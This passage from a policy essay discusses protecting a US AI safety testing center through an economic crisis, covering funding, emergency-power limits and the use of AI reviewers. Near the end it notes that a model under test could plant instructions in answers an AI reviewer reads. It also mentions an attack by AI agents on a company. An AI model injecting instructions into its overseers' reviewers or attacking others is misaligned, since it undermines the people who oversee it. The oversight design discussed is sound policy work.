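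A statute also can't make a president appoint a good director or listen to one. The bill is still worth passing, because closing the center would then take a vote in Congress. The bill has bipartisan support. The America First Policy Institute wants the center written into law partly so that a future Democratic administration can't give it diversity work.

### Moving the center or creating a department

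Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center from the Commerce Department to the Energy, Defense or State Department. Transformer explains that Commerce's mission is economic growth, which can conflict with safety, and the conflict would be sharper in a recession. The Energy Department looks like the best alternative because it has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Developers might trust the Defense Department less after its dispute with Anthropic.

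Moving an agency takes managers' time and can weaken it. When Congress combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, the disaster agency FEMA stopped reporting directly to the president. Critics partly blamed this for FEMA's poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. If lawmakers want to move CAISSI, they should do it well before a crisis. The AI Security and Innovation Act only permits a study of moving the center within the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency there.

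Orynbayev (2026), in *We need a Department of AI*, proposes a full department with its own agencies, audits and fines. Orynbayev was deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan during the 2008 financial crisis, and argues partly on economic grounds that another serious incident, like the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, could scare investors into abandoning the companies that support American growth. If that is right, testing helps prevent a crash, so finance officials have a reason to protect it.

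A Department of AI would give oversight a seat in the cabinet and enough staff to write laws quickly. But Congress would have to create it, and staffing it would take years, which may be longer than the safety-research window lasts. The departments Orynbayev uses as models, Energy and Agriculture, also promote the industries they deal with. A Department of AI that both oversaw and promoted the industry could repeat the conflict of interest that helped to end the Atomic Energy Commission.

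### Keeping officials' attention

**Separate teams** help keep an economic rescue from pulling senior officials away from AI oversight. Critics say the Bank of England concentrated on inflation before 2008 and paid too little attention to the safety of the financial system. Since 2013, one of its committees has set interest rates and another has watched for financial dangers. The White House could similarly name an AI safety official who has no role in bailouts or unemployment relief.

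Separating the rescue team from the safety team can fail if the rescue team makes a deal with a struggling developer without consulting the safety team. The safety team should therefore write standard terms now for any future rescue. These could include access for government testers, protection of model weights if the company goes bankrupt, and a ban on dropping safety tests to save money.

Laws drafted in advance save time once leaders are ready to act. Chatham House cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an agreement to phase down a group of gases used in cooling, whose American-led draft was ready years before governments adopted it. A draft law or treaty should settle its scope and main duties, be divided into parts that officials can select to suit the crisis, and rely on existing enforcement bodies.

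A draft AI law can go out of date before it is enacted. The Great American draft defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that better training methods could make useless. The AI Security and Innovation Act requires the center's director to write a definition and update it. A draft written for later use should do the same.

**Triggers** are conditions that start an action without a new decision. American unemployment insurance, for example, pays extra weeks of benefits in states where unemployment passes set levels. A trigger for AI oversight could require the Commerce Department to lend staff to CAISI if, for two quarters in a row, CAISI finished testing models only after their release.

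A badly designed trigger can do harm at the worst time. In 2011, Congress set up automatic across-the-board spending cuts to force its members to agree on better ones. They didn't agree, and the cuts took effect in 2013. Lawmakers should also reject triggers that suspend AI rules when unemployment rises, like the one California voters voted down for their state's climate law.

Rehearsals show whether people know their roles, but they are useful only if somebody has the time and authority to fix the problems they reveal. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a British simulation of a flu pandemic, which showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe outbreak. When COVID-19 arrived, the government had not acted on all the lessons, partly because preparations for Brexit had taken staff away. An exercise for AI oversight should simulate a recession in which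 half the usual officials are unavailable.

**Expert channels between countries** let testers keep sharing information while their leaders are busy with a crisis. During the WannaCry attack, technical experts worked together outside normal diplomacy. Chatham House proposes rapid-response teams from allied AI institutes and emergency lines between decision-makers, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. AISI could use such a channel to warn American officials about a model if cuts had weakened CAISI.

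These channels depend on individuals and on permission to share information. If two experienced testers leave, their contacts may go with them. A government may also forbid its institute to discuss a secret model. AISI can reduce this risk by signing agreements directly with American developers, as long as the US government allows it.

### Limits on emergency powers

Emergency powers let officials restrict a dangerous model quickly, but officials can also use them to punish a company, and they may keep the powers after the danger has passed. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Congress should attach limits when it grants such a power, because a president can veto a later bill to add them.

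An **expiry date** works only if someone other than the president must approve extensions. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Britain's 30-day limit would not have affected the American order against Anthropic, which lasted 18 days. A 14-day limit, with Congress voting on any extension, would have forced the Commerce Department to explain itself or lift the order. But a divided Congress might let a necessary order lapse, so the law could guarantee a quick vote.

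Reporting duties reduce secrecy. The White House has not published its voluntary testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A law could require officials to publish each emergency order within 48 hours, with its legal basis and the conditions for lifting it, and to send any secret details to congressional committees. But reports achieve little if nobody acts on them. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires both chambers of Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, yet neither voted on ending one until 2019.

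Requiring a technical assessment would make officials hear from testers before acting. In June, Anthropic claimed that other models had the same weaknesses as its own. CAISSI could check such a claim by running the same attack on several models. Its written assessment should state what the model can do that others can't, and whether the order would reduce the danger. Officials facing an immediate threat could act first and get the assessment within three days.

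Testers can give in to pressure. The FDA may authorize an unapproved drug in an emergency only if it finds that the drug may be effective. In March 2020, after President Trump had praised hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19, the FDA authorized it for some hospital patients, then withdrew the authorization in June. CAISI would face similar pressure now that some of its staff informally report to the White House. Giving testers the right to publish dissents would help, as would a later review by an independent inspector.

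### Using AI to do more with fewer people

AI could help a testing body through a hiring freeze. IFP explains that testers have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly, guessed by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. AI can do much of this reading and can also write test software.

Suppose such tasks take 60 percent of testers' time and AI does them five times faster. A job that took 100 hours would then take 52. A 22-person center might lose eight people in a two-year freeze, but the remaining 14 could do the work of about 27. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, the other 40 hours of the job would remain, so testers could do at most two and a half times as much work. Those hours go to deciding what to test and what the results mean, which depends on senior researchers.

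The government also has trouble running AI on secret material. The America First Policy Institute reports that in 2025 a senior official at US Central Command called 28 advanced chips a significant amount of classified computing power. Commercial data centers use tens of thousands. AI agents add a security risk, because attackers can hide instructions in a document that an agent reads. A model under test could likewise place instructions in the answers that an AI reviewer reads.

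The best AI reviewers are models made by the companies under oversight. A reviewer may share the blind spots of a model from the same developer, and the company could learn what testers were looking for from their requests. Access is also uncertain. A testing body that relied on Fable 5 would have lost its reviewer on June 12, when Anthropic shut the model off for everyone.

A testing body can reduce its dependence on any one developer by buying from at least two, running the models on government machines, and keeping an open-weight model, though probably a weaker one, as a backup. It should also plant known faults in the material the AI reviews. If the AI finds all 50 planted faults, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it misses no more than 6 percent of faults of that kind. Real faults may be harder to spot, so people should still read a random sample.

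### A checklist for a government

| Preparation | Done when | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Secure money | the testing body has two years' funding, or fees with a spending floor and a reserve | Congress repeats last year's figure, or fees replace tax money |
| Keep staff | a permanent director is in post and testers are exempt from freezes | borrowed staff fill permanent jobs |
| Establish legal authority | closing the testing body would take a vote in the legislature | the law is close to expiring and nobody has drafted a renewal |
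| Protect attention | a named safety official has no role in economic rescues | that official joins the rescue team |
| Prepare to act | rescue terms, triggers and draft laws are ready and rehearsed | officials postpone the exercise or ignore its lessons |
| Limit emergency powers | orders expire, and officials must publish them and get a technical assessment | testers hear about an order from the news |
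| Use AI safely | the testing body has two suppliers and checks for missed faults | months pass and no tester has overruled the AI |

Without a new law or more money, the US administration could appoint a permanent director of CAISI, let it publish its research again and release the testing framework.
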